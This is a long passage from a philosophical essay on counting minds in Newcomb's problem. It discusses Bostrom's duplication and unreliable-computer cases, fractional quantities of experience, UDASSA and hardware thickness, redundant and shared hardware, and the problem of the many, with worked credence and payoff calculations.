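The engineer does the same to every wire, logic gate and memory register, and adjusts the power supply so that each half ends with the current and voltage of the original. Step 1 has one stream of experience and step 4 has two. The doubling cannot happen at step 2, because an imaginary plane has no effect on anything. Step 4 only adds distance between circuits that already work independently, so the doubling must happen at step 3.

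No current crosses the middle of the wire before or after the engineer inserts the sheet, but the sheet changes what would happen under other conditions. Before step 3, a blockage in the upper half would have sent current around it through the lower half. Afterwards, current could not take that detour, and if the two halves received different inputs, each would compute its own result. Bostrom concludes that the number of minds depends partly on what each part would do if another part behaved differently (counterfactual dependence). Colin Klein's theory of computation, which uses the dispositions of parts, implies the same conclusion, because the halves have no separate dispositions to conduct or block a signal until the sheet is in place.

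Some philosophers may give up computationalism rather than accept that a thin sheet could create a second mind. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, list "slicing problems" among 14 prominent challenges to the possibility of consciousness in digital systems. An agent who gave up computationalism for this reason would give the predictor's model a weight of 0, however reliable its parts were.

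### Cases between one mind and two

Bostrom finds that if the insulation is added gradually, the result depends on how it is added. The table lists the cases under his labels. The last three concern a single computer with unreliable parts.

| Case | What happens | Bostrom's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Engineers insulate the two halves one component at a time | Fragments of the experience exist twice, each of them in full |
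| 2a | Leaky insulation opens or closes at random at the start, and rarely or never changes again | The same as case 1 |
| 2b | The insulation could leak at any moment, but by luck it never does | Duplication may be a matter of degree |
| 2b(i) | A chance device could disable any component, but disables none | The program runs |
| 2b(ii) | Chance devices disable some components, which give the right outputs by accident | The computer only mimics the program |
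| 2b(iii) | Every component is inherently probabilistic, and all happen to respond correctly | There is a fractional quantity of the whole experience |

In Case 1, engineers first replace one gate with two parallel gates, whose outputs merge before the next gate. This does not duplicate any experience, because a single gate is too simple to produce one. As engineers extend the insulated stretch and leave it in place for longer, it becomes complex enough that it would have produced a piece of experience by itself. That piece then exists twice, so the number of copies of each piece is still a whole number. For example, the computer might produce two copies of a visual experience but only one copy of the accompanying thoughts.

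In case 2, the insulation lets each signal through with probability P, so it does nothing when P is 1 and insulates perfectly when P is 0. Suppose P is high and the outcome is determined at random many times during the run. Signals will normally cross between the halves constantly and keep them working as one computer. Very rarely, every signal might happen to stay on its own side throughout, and the halves would then behave like two computers purely by luck. Bostrom suggests that a system must be somewhat reliable to count as carrying out a computation. Reliability comes in degrees, so duplication might too, and one could ask whether such a system has 1.78 experiences.

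A weight of 1.78 would raise the agent's credence in being the model to 0.64, but it could not change the agent's choice, because the threshold K/M is below 1 in any normal version of Newcomb's problem and a weight of 1 already favours one-boxing. Weights below 1 can change the choice, and Bostrom's example of a single unreliable computer produces them.

A computer with very unreliable gates usually fails to follow its program. Bostrom considers the rare run in which every output is correct. In cases 2b(i) and 2b(ii), each gate has a reliable core that a chance device can switch off. When the device leaves every core on, all the gates work and the program runs normally. When it switches some cores off and those gates' random outputs happen to be right, those gates aren't responding to their inputs, and the computer only appears to run the program.

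In case 2b(iii), the gates contain no reliable part. An ordinary AND gate outputs 1 when both its inputs are 1, and otherwise 0. Bostrom's probabilistic version does this with a probability of 0.99, whatever its inputs, and nothing inside it separates a proper response from an accident. In a series of computers whose gates range from fully reliable to purely random, considering only the runs in which every output is right, the first computer definitely runs the program and the last definitely does not. Within each computer, the gates are all equally unreliable, so there is no reason to think that one fragment of the experience exists rather than another. Bostrom also thinks it implausible that a tiny loss of reliability could remove the whole experience at once.

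Bostrom concludes that the quantity of experience falls smoothly along the series while its content stays the same. One of the computers might produce 0.85 of a mind. When the quantity of a pain falls from 1 unit to 0.3, the pain feels no milder. There is less pain only in the sense that there is less when one person is in pain than when two people are in the same pain. Bostrom distinguishes this from falling asleep or going under anaesthesia, where the experience also becomes more fragmented and diffuse.

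### Quantity and the chance of a correct run

It is easy to confuse this quantity with the probability that the computer works. Suppose a program uses 1,000 gates once each, and each is right 99% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that all of them are right is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004,

or about one run in 23,000. Bostrom's quantity is the amount of experience in that one run, given that it occurs, and it could be as high as 0.85. With 10,000 gates of the same kind, the probability of a correct run falls to about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The reliability of each gate, on which Bostrom makes the quantity depend, is still 0.99.

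An agent facing a predictor needs to know both the probability p that a correct run exists and the quantity q of experience in it. Suppose that failed runs contain nothing like the agent's experience, and that credence is proportional to the quantity of experience. Thirding then gives the model a weight of p × q. If the predictor makes one run on the 1,000 gates, and q is 0.85, the weight is about 0.00004. At the usual stakes, one-boxing is worse by $963. If the predictor instead repeats the run until every gate works correctly in a single run, and the agent knows this, p is 1 and the weight is 0.85. One-boxing is then better by $458,919. An agent who mistook a single run's chance of success for the quantity of experience would wrongly take both boxes in the second case.

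### A quantity without a formula

Bostrom says that the quantity rises smoothly with the reliability of the parts, from 0 for random parts to 1 for perfect ones, but he gives no function. Schwitzgebel and Nelson cite him as holding a view similar to theirs in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole Number* (2025). They acknowledge that it is not obvious what would make a system 0.8 of a conscious subject rather than some other fraction. Their example uses the theory that consciousness requires a "global workspace", which broadcasts information across a mind. Even if a workspace of size 1,000 gave no subjects and one of size 2,000 gave exactly one, the number in between could rise linearly, logarithmically or along an S-shaped curve.

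Bostrom's gates leave at least as much freedom. Let r be the probability that a gate gives the correct output, so r is 0.5 for a gate whose output is a coin toss and 1 for a perfect gate. The three rules below are new illustrations. Each gives a quantity that rises smoothly from 0 at r = 0.5 to 1 at r = 1.

| Quantity of experience in a correct run | r = 0.999 | r = 0.99 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
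| 2r − 1 | 0.998 | 0.98 | 0.8 |
| (2r − 1)¹⁰ | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| (2r − 1)¹⁰⁰⁰, with one factor for each of 1,000 gates | 0.14 | 0.000000002 | practically 0 |

When r is 0.9 and the transparent box holds $500,000, the rule 2r − 1 favours taking one box, and the other two rules favour taking both. When r is 0.99, the rules disagree even at the usual stakes, because the bottom rule gives a weight far below a thousandth.

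The answer also depends on what counts as a part. Suppose a computer is built from rows of 50 NOT gates, each of which reverses its input and is right 99% of the time. If each gate is a part, the rule 2r − 1 gives the computer a quantity of 0.98. But an engineer could equally call each row a single part. Errors accumulate along a row, so its final output is right only about 68% of the time, and the rule then gives 0.36. With $500,000 in the transparent box, the agent would take one box under one list of parts and two under the other. Multiplying one factor for each gate avoids this problem, at least for simple rows of gates, but the product is tiny for any large computer whose parts are noticeably noisy.

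Reliability also depends on which program the computer is supposed to be running. A gate that is right 99% of the time is an imperfect AND gate, but it perfectly implements a gate that follows the AND rule with a probability of 0.99. The computer is therefore unreliable if the mind depends on the exact program, but if a slightly random version would produce the same mind, the computer may be running that version flawlessly.

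The same question arises for the original, since nerve cells are noisy too. If their noise counts as unreliability, the original might have a quantity of 0.5. A simulation of the same thoughts on nearly perfect hardware would then have twice the original's quantity and a weight of 2. But if random variation is part of the program a brain runs, the original has a quantity of 1. Bostrom does not say how to choose between these descriptions.

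### Fractional or indeterminate

The number of minds may be indeterminate, in which case a formula would have no true number between 0 and 1 to give. Schwitzgebel and Nelson distinguish an intermediate number of subjects, such as exactly 0.3589, from an indeterminate one, which is neither definitely 0 nor definitely 1. They argue that consciousness depends on processes too messy for subjects always to come in definite whole numbers, and that it would be surprising if a subject always appeared in a single instant as a system gradually changed. Either intermediate or indeterminate numbers would satisfy their thesis. They find that other philosophers accept indeterminacy more readily than fractions, but know of no well-developed naturalist argument against fractions.

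Mogensen's *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2024) gives a detailed account of how indeterminacy might work. The title refers to a thought experiment by David Chalmers in which silicon parts gradually replace a person's neurons without changing how the brain functions. If silicon could not support consciousness, the person's experience would have to vanish suddenly or fade. Chalmers finds sudden loss implausible. He finds fading almost as implausible, because a rational person would keep insisting that dim colours were bright. Bostrom suggests that the quantity of experience could fall while its quality stayed the same, so the person would have nothing to misreport. On Mogensen's account, it can become indeterminate whether the person still has the original experience, though the person definitely has no other experience.

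Mogensen also replies to Bostrom that quantity of experience is not degree of truth, since "someone is in pain" does not become truer when a second person is in pain. Mogensen adds that if the quality of an experience stays fixed until its quantity reaches exactly zero, the experience still disappears suddenly. This second point seems weaker, because a red patch can shrink gradually to nothing while staying equally red. Likewise, if an agent weights the model by quantity of experience, its confidence that it is the model would fall gradually to zero as the quantity did.

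Bostrom accepts that the unreliable computer might be an indeterminate case. Fractional numbers would then refine the ordinary concept of a mind and let us state truths that it is too imprecise to express. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier refusal to decide between Duplication and Unification by verbal convention. If we choose 0.85 to make a vague word more precise, that choice gives an agent no reason to be 46% confident of being the model, the credence that a weight of 0.85 produces.

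Whether the quantity is unknown or indeterminate matters for the agent's choice. Suppose an agent knows that a correct run exists, but gives 1% credence to a rule that makes the run's quantity 0.98 and 99% to a rule that makes it almost zero. If credence follows quantity, thirding gives the model a weight of about 0.0098, which is enough for one-boxing at the usual stakes. The agent can therefore decide without knowing which rule is correct. But averaging over the rules assumes that one of them is correct. If the quantity is indeterminate, there is no correct rule for the agent to assign credence to, and it may have to use a range of weights.

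### From quantity to credence

Even a definite quantity would not by itself tell an agent how confident to be. Bostrom's argument from the temperature readings relies on a further "methodological postulate", which Bostrom defends elsewhere, to get from the frequency of experiences to evidence. Bostrom does not extend this postulate to fractions when discussing unreliable computers. *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* (2007) explicitly connects quantity to probability. Citing Bostrom, it defines the "measure" of a type of conscious observation as the quantity of observations with that experience, and it uses the measure to obtain effective probabilities. It takes the measure to be proportional to the number of times physical systems implement the computation.

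There is a reasonable argument for extending this to fractions. If an agent should be twice as confident that it is one of two exact models as that it is the original, then its credence already depends on the number of experiences. Bostrom holds that 0.85 of an experience is less than one in the same sense that one is less than two. It would be odd for credence to depend on the quantity between one and two but not between zero and one.

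Elga's Indifference instead gives a model with a quantity of 0.3 a weight of 1, because the model still has exactly the agent's experiences and memories. With $500,000 in the transparent box, one-boxing is then better than two-boxing by $250,000, whereas under weighting by quantity it is worse by about $154,000.

A defender of fractional weights could answer that Indifference compares whole individuals, and that 0.3 of a mind is not one. Bostrom does suggest that subjects of experience may come in fractions. Applying Indifference to partial minds would also have an awkward consequence: the model's weight would stay at 1 as its gates became less reliable, then fall to 0 when the last trace of experience disappeared. Weighting by quantity avoids that jump, which is probably the best reason to prefer it. That reason should matter little to anyone who agrees with Weatherson or Adlam that even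 two whole and identical minds need not receive equal credence.

Credence can also differ from the number of experiences under Unification, as when Tappenden's Dr. Evil has a single experience but a credence of 2/3 in seeing the Earth. The ethical use of quantity is a separate matter, since someone might think that 0.3 of a pain is 0.3 times as bad without giving a weight of 0.3 to being the one who has it. The ethical question is also open. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* asks whether, if consciousness comes in degrees, pains of the same intensity could differ in their degree of consciousness in a way that affects how bad they are.

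### How stable the credences are

Duplication avoids the jump in Neal's example of two identical runs whose colours come to differ slightly. It counts two experiences from the start, so the agent's credence in being a model does not change. If the agent counted experiences under Unification, that credence would jump when the colours began to differ, because one experience would become two.

Small changes in reliability also change the weight only gradually if the unknown function is smooth, though it may still be steep. Under the rule with one factor for each of 1,000 gates, improving each gate's reliability from 99% to 99.9% raises the quantity from almost nothing to 0.14. Gates with a reliable core are more troublesome. In case 2b(ii), Bostrom says that the computer fails to run the program because some of its gates were switched off, even though every output was right. If one such gate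 among thousands is enough, a single accident takes the model from a whole mind to none, the kind of jump Bostrom rejects for probabilistic gates. Otherwise, Bostrom needs a rule for how many switched-off gates are enough.

The same gates are also a problem for the test of redescription. Suppose each gate has a core that a chance device disables 2% of the time, and that a disabled gate outputs 0 or 1 at random. The gate is then right 99% of the time, like Bostrom's probabilistic AND gate. In a correct run of 1,000 such gates, about ten will have been right by accident, and the probability that none were is about 0.00004. Almost every correct run is therefore an example of case 2b(ii) and contains no implementation of the program. If the gates are instead inherently probabilistic, the same outputs with the same probabilities give a fraction of a mind.

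So an agent would need to know whether the randomness belongs to the gate or to something that interferes with it. For real hardware, the answer may depend only on how we describe the system. When heat makes a transistor misfire, an engineer can call the heat an outside disturbance to a reliable part, or treat the misfires as part of the transistor's behavior. Bostrom grants that the core-and-switch model may not suit every kind of unreliability, but does not say how to tell which kinds it suits.

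The effect of redundancy depends on how the engineer builds it in. Bostrom's case 1 implies that doubling each reliable gate and immediately merging the outputs leaves the number of minds unchanged, so this backup does not affect the agent's credence. A second, insulated circuit that runs the entire program does add a mind, even if the predictor never looks at its output. *Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class* (2013) draws a similar conclusion about a computer that runs every computation twice for reliability, provided that all duplicate simulations count separately. Credences based on quantity therefore fail the test of added redundancy when the backup is a complete second circuit.

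## Thicker and redundant hardware

On Bostrom's account, adding a second insulated circuit can add a mind, but adding copper to an existing wire cannot. Some theorists hold instead that a computer twice as thick contains twice as much experience, even before anyone divides it. If they are right, an agent that may be the predictor's model needs to know both what program the predictor's computer runs and how much material the computer contains.

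### How briefly a program can find an experience

The most detailed case for counting thickness comes from the theory UDASSA ("universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption"). According to the wiki page *UDASSA*, Wei Dai first proposed it on the everything-list, an email forum about the idea that all possible worlds exist. Hal Finney summarised it there in *UD + ASSA* (2005). Paul Christiano apparently reached the idea independently in *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* (2011), then added a note crediting Dai.

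A universal Turing machine is an abstract computer that can run any program. The universal distribution gives each possible output the probability that this machine will produce it if coin tosses supply its program one bit at a time. A particular program of n bits turns up with a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, so an output that some short program can produce is far more probable than one that needs a long program. Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* puts an output's probability, or "measure", at roughly one half to the power of the length of the shortest program that produces it.

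The absolute self-selection assumption applies these measures to "observer-moments", periods of experience too short to contain any noticeable change. Under this assumption, you reason as if your present observer-moment were drawn at random from all of them, with higher-measure ones more likely to be drawn. Finney suspects that the shortest programs for experiences like ours have two parts, one that creates a universe and one that finds the observer inside it. Writing out the experience directly would take many more bits.

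The theory can be applied to Newcomb's problem, although neither author does so. The original and the model live in the same universe, so the part of the program that creates the universe makes no difference to their relative weight. If the shortest instructions for finding the original take a bits and those for finding the model take b bits, the weight of the model is

w = 2^(a − b).

A model that takes one more bit to find has a weight of 1/2. At the usual stakes, a model that takes nine more bits has a weight of about 0.00195, and one-boxing is better by $951. With ten more bits the weight is about 0.00098, and two-boxing is better by $23.

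UDASSA is attractive mainly because it can handle infinite universes. If an infinite universe contains infinitely many exact copies of an agent, the agent cannot give them all the same positive credence. Under UDASSA, remote copies take longer to describe, and their weights shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. The drawback is that exact duplicates in the same world can have unequal weights, contrary to Elga's principle of Indifference. A commenter on Christiano's post asks whether a program could save bits by describing someone as the person nearest to a supermassive black hole. If so, moving the predictor's computer might change the agent's credence that it is the model.

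### A computer two atoms thick

Christiano imagines a simulated person running on a computer two atoms thick. Someone splits the computer down the middle into two, each one atom thick and still running the simulation. Christiano expects that, at least in some circumstances, the number of copies doubles but each copy becomes harder to specify, and the two effects cancel out.

Suppose that a program needs L bits to find one layer of atoms. Before the split, one program of this length can point to the upper layer and another to the lower layer, and both produce the same experience. Their combined weight is

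2⁻ᴸ + 2⁻ᴸ = 2⁻⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾,

which is the weight of a single program one bit shorter. Doubling the thickness therefore saves one bit and doubles the weight. After the split, each thin computer has a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so the pair has the same total as the thick computer had. By the same reasoning, a computer 1,000 atoms thick saves about ten bits and has 1,000 times the weight of a single layer.

This removes the need to find a moment at which one experience becomes two. Anyone who counts the thick computer once and the separated pair twice has to say when the change happens. The two layers might already be able to run independently while still touching. Or two separate computers might compare their states every second and destroy themselves if they disagree, and it would be odd if each comparison merged two people into one. Still, philosophers accept vague boundaries for many things that matter, and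 a vague moment of division may be easier to accept than the idea that thick wires contain more experience.

Christiano accepts that the theory means giving up substrate independence, the principle that a computation produces the same experience on any hardware. He considers this an improvement because he found his earlier way of reasoning about simulations badly inconsistent.

The thickness of the original's brain could matter too. *The Anthropic Trilemma* describes Ebborians, imaginary creatures whose brains are flat sheets that can split into thinner sheets. If a predictor modelled an Ebborian on a sheet half as thick as its brain, counting layers would give the model half the original's weight, even though both had the same thoughts.

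### Programs that follow the computer

The thick computer has two equally short descriptions only if the shortest programs locate it by its position in space. A program could instead find the computer at an earlier time and then follow it, using instructions for recognising the same working system as its material changes. Such a program would need almost no change if the computer lost a layer of atoms.

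The difference affects what a simulated person should believe about a coin toss. Suppose she runs on a computer two atoms thick, which loses one layer if the coin lands Heads and keeps both if it lands Tails. If programs locate her by position, her weight after Heads is half her weight after Tails, so before seeing the coin she should favour Tails by two to one. If they locate her by tracking the computer, her weight is nearly the same either way, and she should stay close to even odds.

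Following the computer also has an awkward result. When a thick computer splits in two, the program needs one more bit to specify which half to follow, so each half gets half the weight. But two identical thin computers that engineers had built separately might each get full weight. An agent would then need to know the history of the predictor's hardware, even if machines with different histories were now identical.

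### Survival and bets

Another objection concerns survival. Suppose the simulated person must choose between moving to a computer half as thick and letting a coin toss decide whether the simulation ends. Both options halve her expected measure, but few people would consider them equally bad. A commenter on Christiano's post accepts a similar equivalence for copies and sees no difference between a 50% chance of two copies and one copy for certain. This view is consistent, but it is a lot to accept to avoid a vague boundary.

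The objection is weaker against using thickness to set credences. Someone could think she was twice as likely to be on the thicker of two computers and still not mind being moved to the thinner one. By then, Dai (2007) had rejected UDASSA in *against UD+ASSA, part 2* and suggested that measures could express how much a person cares about different outcomes, which would leave people free to ignore thickness.

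*Double-thick transistors and other subjective phenomena* uses bets to test whether a thicker computer should count for more. Its computers are printed on flat sheets, which an engineer can stick together face to face to make one thick computer and later peel apart. In a version of Sleeping Beauty, a simulated person runs on either one thin computer or two. She does best by betting as if the probability of two computers were 2/3, because when there are two, each places a bet. If the alternatives are one thin computer and one double-thick computer, she places only one bet either way and does best by betting at even odds. Counting thickness would instead give the thicker computer a probability of 2/3 if it were twice as thick, 10/11 if it were ten times as thick, and 1000/1001 if it were a thousand times as thick.

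Neal's bet from the original Sleeping Beauty problem, which pays $2 on Tails and costs $3 on Heads, shows the size of the loss. The person whose computer loses a layer on Heads is offered this bet after the toss but before she sees the coin. If she counts layers, she gives Tails a credence of 2/3 and expects to gain 33 cents. But she loses 50 cents on average, because the coin is fair and, unlike Beauty, she bets only once however it lands.

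The post also argues that a thick computer does not behave like two people. If you ask how many meals to order for it, you get the same answer as for a thin computer, because both run the same program. A programmer could make it measure its own thickness and give its desires more weight the thicker it is. But that would be just another preference, and the programmer could equally make it care more about things at high tide.

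The argument about behaviour is strong against anyone who thinks that bets reveal how much experience there is, but weaker against Bostrom's idea that the quantity of an experience can change without changing what the person says or does. Betting is also not always a safe guide to probability, according to the post itself. Even so, the bets remove one of the main reasons to think that credence should follow the number of copies, at least where the extra copies are only layers of one machine.

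### Which program is shortest

UDASSA favours thick hardware only if the shortest programs find experiences by position, and nobody has shown that they do. A program that picked points in space and looked for a mind at each one would favour large computers, but a program that chose from a list of all the computers would ignore their size. Christiano describes a program that points to the network of causal relationships that makes up a person's thoughts. To apply his description, we would need to know whether a thick wire contains one such network or two, which is what we hoped to use UDASSA to settle.

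The length of a program also depends on the universal machine that runs it. Dai points out that there are infinitely many such machines and no known reason to prefer one. Finney considers the universal distribution a natural choice because it stays within a constant factor of the distribution from any other universal machine. That constant matters little when predicting a long sequence of data, since the data eventually outweigh it, but it matters here because the dispute about the two-atom computer is itself about a factor of two. A change of machine can easily add ten bits to a program, which cuts its weight by a factor of about 1,000. At the usual stakes, that is enough to reduce the weight of an exact model from 1 to the threshold.

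Universal measures are also uncomputable, so no general method can prove that a program is the shortest. Finney replies that approximations are good enough in practice. That may be true for comparing a simple law of physics with a complicated one, but an agent deciding whether thickness counts double needs accuracy to within a single bit. UDASSA therefore fails the test of redescription in practice, because two agents with the same information about the predictor could use different universal machines and get very different weights.

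### A computer that takes a majority vote

Redundant hardware makes these rules easier to compare. The predictor's computer could carry out every operation on three gates at once and pass on the majority result. Engineers use this design where a fault would be serious, as in spacecraft. As long as no gate fails, the computer produces the same results as it would with one gate per operation.

If programs find experiences by position, UDASSA gives this computer at least three times the weight of a plain one, because a program can read each result from any of the three gates. A program could also switch between gates, so a run of 1,000 operations has 3¹⁰⁰⁰ possible routes through the machine. But a program needs about 1,585 extra bits to specify a typical route, which cancels out the number of routes. Together, they add no more than about the weight of one extra direct description.

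By Bostrom's criterion there is only one experience, because the three results merge before the next operation. But suppose an engineer saves power by having the three insulated circuits vote only once every million operations. If each circuit does enough between votes to produce experience by itself, there are three experiences instead of one, even though no prediction changes.

Jacques Mallah, who proposed the many-computations interpretation of quantum mechanics, also needs a way to count implementations. A simple count would give absurd results. For example, a computer that uses colliding balls as logic gates might have 11 channels for the balls, with only one in use. A description of the computation can include or leave out each of the ten idle channels, so the same process has 1,024 descriptions. Adding idle channels shouldn't multiply the experience.

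Mallah therefore looks for a criterion of independence. Requiring each implementation to depend on something that the others do not is too weak, because different combinations of idle channels can satisfy it. A stricter proposal, full independence, counts implementations separately only if the computational state of one does not restrict the states of the others. For some systems, Mallah adds that any change in an implementation's state must involve a change in the part of the system that it does not share. Under these conditions, the parts of a single ball do not count as separate implementations, since the ball would break up if they moved differently. The light that reflects off a ball does not count either, because it carries information about the ball's position but no separate computation.

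By this standard, neither the layers of a thick wire nor the three voting gates are independent. Three insulated circuits are independent if they could have received different inputs. If the predictor's design always gives them the same input, the answer depends on whether we consider only what could happen under that design or also what would happen if an engineer rewired it, and the standard of full independence does not specify which.

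Mallah thinks that size sometimes matters. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch of the world. To match the frequencies physicists observe, a branch must count in proportion to its squared amplitude, a kind of size. That makes it less strange for credence to depend on a physical quantity, but it gives no reason to choose the thickness of a wire as that quantity.

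The table gives the weight of each kind of machine relative to a plain one running the same program.

| Rule | Two atoms thick instead of one | Vote after every operation | Three insulated circuits, one vote at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDASSA, finding the machine by position | 2 | 3 or more | 3 |
| UDASSA, following the machine | About 1 | About 1 | 1 to 3, depending on the circuits' history |
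| Bostrom's criterion | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Mallah's full independence | 1 | 1 | 3, if their inputs could have differed |
| Mass | 2 | About 3 | About 3 |

Bostrom's criterion gives one experience when the gates are reliable, but redundancy can still change the weight when they are noisy. Suppose each gate is right 99% of the time, failures are independent, and the vote counter never fails. A majority vote of three gates is then right about 99.97% of the time. Under the rule that multiplies together a factor of 2r − 1 for each of 1,000 gates, voting raises the quantity of experience in a correct run from almost nothing to 0.55 if each group of three counts as one part. If all 3,000 gates count as parts, voting makes the quantity even smaller than it was without voting.

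Neal raises the question of redundant hardware when discussing participants that are computer programs. A predictor could predict such a participant perfectly by running an exact copy on a faster computer in the same artificial surroundings. The original and the model might then differ only in their hardware. By Bostrom's criterion, two such computers produce two conscious beings, while the single computer in Neal's example, which duplicates every operation, produces one. Neal leaves open whether an artificial participant should make the same choice as a human.

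### Grams, seconds and shared chips

Suppose weight is proportional to mass. None of these theorists proposes this rule, but it is easy to calculate with. A human brain has a mass of about 1.4 kilograms, so a 1-gram computer running an exact model would get a weight of about 0.0007. That is below the usual threshold of 0.001, so two-boxing is better by $286. A 2-gram computer would get a weight of about 0.0014, and one-boxing would be better by $428.

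The difference in what the agent receives is much larger. If the model always chooses as the original does, an agent that follows this rule gets $1,000 when the computer's mass is 1 gram and $1,000,000 when it is 2 grams. It is also unclear which parts to weigh, since a chip has a casing and perhaps a fan, and much of a brain's mass is water.

Speed causes a similar problem for UDASSA. Neal's predictor normally has to run its simulation faster than real life to fill the boxes before the original starts deliberating. If programs find an observer-moment by its position in time as well as space, a slower process gives them more moments to point to. A model that ran 1,000 times as fast as the original would spend a thousandth as long in each state, so its weight, all else equal, would be 0.001, exactly at the threshold. On a slightly faster computer, the same model would give the agent a reason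 to take both boxes.

It may be impossible to say how much hardware belongs to a particular model. The graphics processors that run large language models often interleave the calculations for many conversations. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors of a GPU cluster?*, considers what happens when these calculations run together, if each would produce consciousness when run alone. Shiller finds two coherent views, one allowing many interwoven minds and the other at most one, and sees no clear way to choose between them. Campero and colleagues add that the experiences might blend, or that one subject might have slices of different experiences in turn.

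A single conversation can also use several pieces of hardware. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) lists several candidates for the individual: the abstract model, the hardware that runs it for a time, a "virtual instance" that need not stay on one piece of hardware, and a "thread" that lasts through a conversation. The philosopher David Chalmers prefers threads, which may be spread over different machines and even different models. On that view, we can learn little about the individual from the mass of any one machine.

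Suppose a predictor uses a 100-gram chip to interleave simulations of 100 people, including the agent. If the agent's model gets an equal share of the chip's mass, it has 1 gram and a weight of 0.0007, which favours two-boxing. If it gets the whole chip, because the whole chip carries out its calculations, its weight is 0.07, which favours one-boxing. If the chip supports at most one mind, there may be no separate model of the agent to weight.

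In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) uses two methods to estimate how many digital minds there may be in the coming decades. One predicts how widely people will adopt them for particular uses, and the other starts from trends in chip production and efficiency. Total computing power may be useful for estimating a whole population, but an agent facing a predictor needs to know how much of that power to assign to one model.

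### The cost of counting redundant hardware

At some stakes, counting redundant hardware loses an agent money. Suppose the transparent box holds $1,000 and the prize is only $1,500, so the threshold is about 0.67. The predictor tosses a fair coin. On Heads it runs an exact simulation of the agent and fills the opaque box accordingly, and on Tails it guesses at random, so it is right 75% of the time.

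If a simulation counts once, thirding gives the model a weight of 0.5, and two-boxing is better by $167. An engineer then replaces the computer with one that does every operation three times and takes the majority result. An agent that counts the hardware three times now gives the model a weight of 1.5 and is 60% confident of being the model. It calculates that one-boxing is better by $500.

The new computer makes the same predictions as the old one. An agent that always takes one box still gets the prize 75% of the time, for an average of $1,125. An agent that always takes both gets $1,000 plus a 25% chance of the prize, for an average of $1,375. Counting the extra gates therefore costs the agent $250 on average, a loss the agent could have calculated before the problem began.

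Someone who believes that thicker hardware contains more experience can reply that the higher credence is still correct, since accurate beliefs about oneself do not always make money. Someone who accepts thirding because it wins bets cannot give this reply, because tripling the weight loses money here.

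## Counting copies without sharp boundaries

The rules so far assume that someone has already identified which machine is the model. This is harder if being a copy comes in degrees, because many systems in the predictor's computer and elsewhere may then qualify as the agent to some extent. The agent then needs a *measure*, a rule that assigns weights to all these systems together. Four demands on a measure seem natural, and the last two extend the earlier tests of a slight change and a new description.

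- *Additivity.* If two copies share nothing, their combined weight is the sum of their separate weights.
- *No double counting.* If two copies overlap, whatever they share counts once.
- *Continuity.* A slight change in a copy, or in how much two copies overlap, changes the total only slightly.
- *Independence from description.* The total does not depend on how anyone divides the hardware into parts or describes the program.

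### A machine that can spare a part

Suppose the predictor runs an exact model on a machine of 1,000 parts, and the machine would still run the model if it lost any one part. The machine minus its first part is then also a system that runs the model, and it already exists inside the whole machine. The same is true of the machine minus any other single part. Together with the whole machine, that makes 1,001 systems where we would ordinarily count one. If the machine could lose any two parts and still run the model, there would be 500,501.

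The original has the same problem. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and can surely spare any one of them, so this method counts about 86 billion originals. An exact model on the 1,000-part machine then has a weight of about a hundred-millionth, and the agent should take both boxes. If an engineer instead lists the machine's trillion transistors as its parts, and the machine can spare any one of them, the weight is about 12 and the agent should take one box.

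This is a case of the "problem of the many", which the philosopher Peter Unger introduced in 1980. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Many* (2003) explains it with clouds. A cloud has no sharp edge, so millions of slightly different collections of droplets are equally good candidates for being the cloud. If all of them are clouds, the sky contains millions of clouds, and if none of them is, it contains no cloud. Reducing Suffering's *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation* similarly asks whether China minus one person would be another mind if all of China formed one collective mind.

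In *Why Aren't I Part of a Whale?*, Builes and Hare draw a strange conclusion from this way of counting. They combine the views that any collection of material things composes a further thing, that a person has finitely many smallest parts, and that whether a thing is conscious depends only on how it is in itself. On these views, Barack Obama minus one skin cell is conscious, because an exactly similar man who never had that cell would be conscious. Each extra particle roughly doubles the number of such collections. Builes and Hare differ in weight by about 20 kilograms, so the heavier one has at least 2 to the power of 2 × 10²⁷ times as many parts. If every conscious thing deserves equal credence, anyone who accepts the three views should expect to be part of the heaviest conscious animal on Earth, presumably a whale. Finding that you are not part of a whale would be overwhelming evidence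 against the three views together.

There are two ways to avoid this conclusion. The more modest is to deny that learning who you are should change your beliefs about what the world contains. This doesn't help an agent facing a predictor, because the agent would still be almost certain of being whichever of the original and the model had more conscious parts. The stronger response is to deny that each conscious thing should get an equal share of credence. On this view, all the conscious parts of one person are aware of exactly the same things, so credence should go to the group as a whole, and the original and the model would get half each. But applying this view requires deciding whether an exact model is aware of the same things as the original or only of things just like them, which reopens the dispute over Duplication.

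Other repairs come from the debate about clouds. Lewis suggested that people usually count things as one if they are almost identical, or, on another reading, if they overlap. For example, someone who draws both diagonals of a square can truly say that it contains four triangles, ignoring the four larger ones that overlap them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people do not always count this way, since they may count three routes to the office even if all three start at the same front door.

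Supervaluationists say instead that "cloud" is vague. Each acceptable way of making it precise selects exactly one collection of droplets, so "there is one cloud" is true on all of them. This would suit a predictor case well, because every precise version would contain one original and one model. Segal, in *Materialism and Mental Manyism*, argues that the method works less well for minds. It seems that a thing either has experiences or has none, whatever words we use, whereas whether something is a tree may depend on how we use the word "tree". Segal also thinks the extra subjects would matter morally, so that a surgeon with one kidney to give should prefer the patient with the larger surface area, who would contain more overlapping people. Weatherson (2003), in *Many Many Problems*, reports Neil McKinnon's more general objection that nobody can give a plausible theory of which precise versions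 are acceptable.

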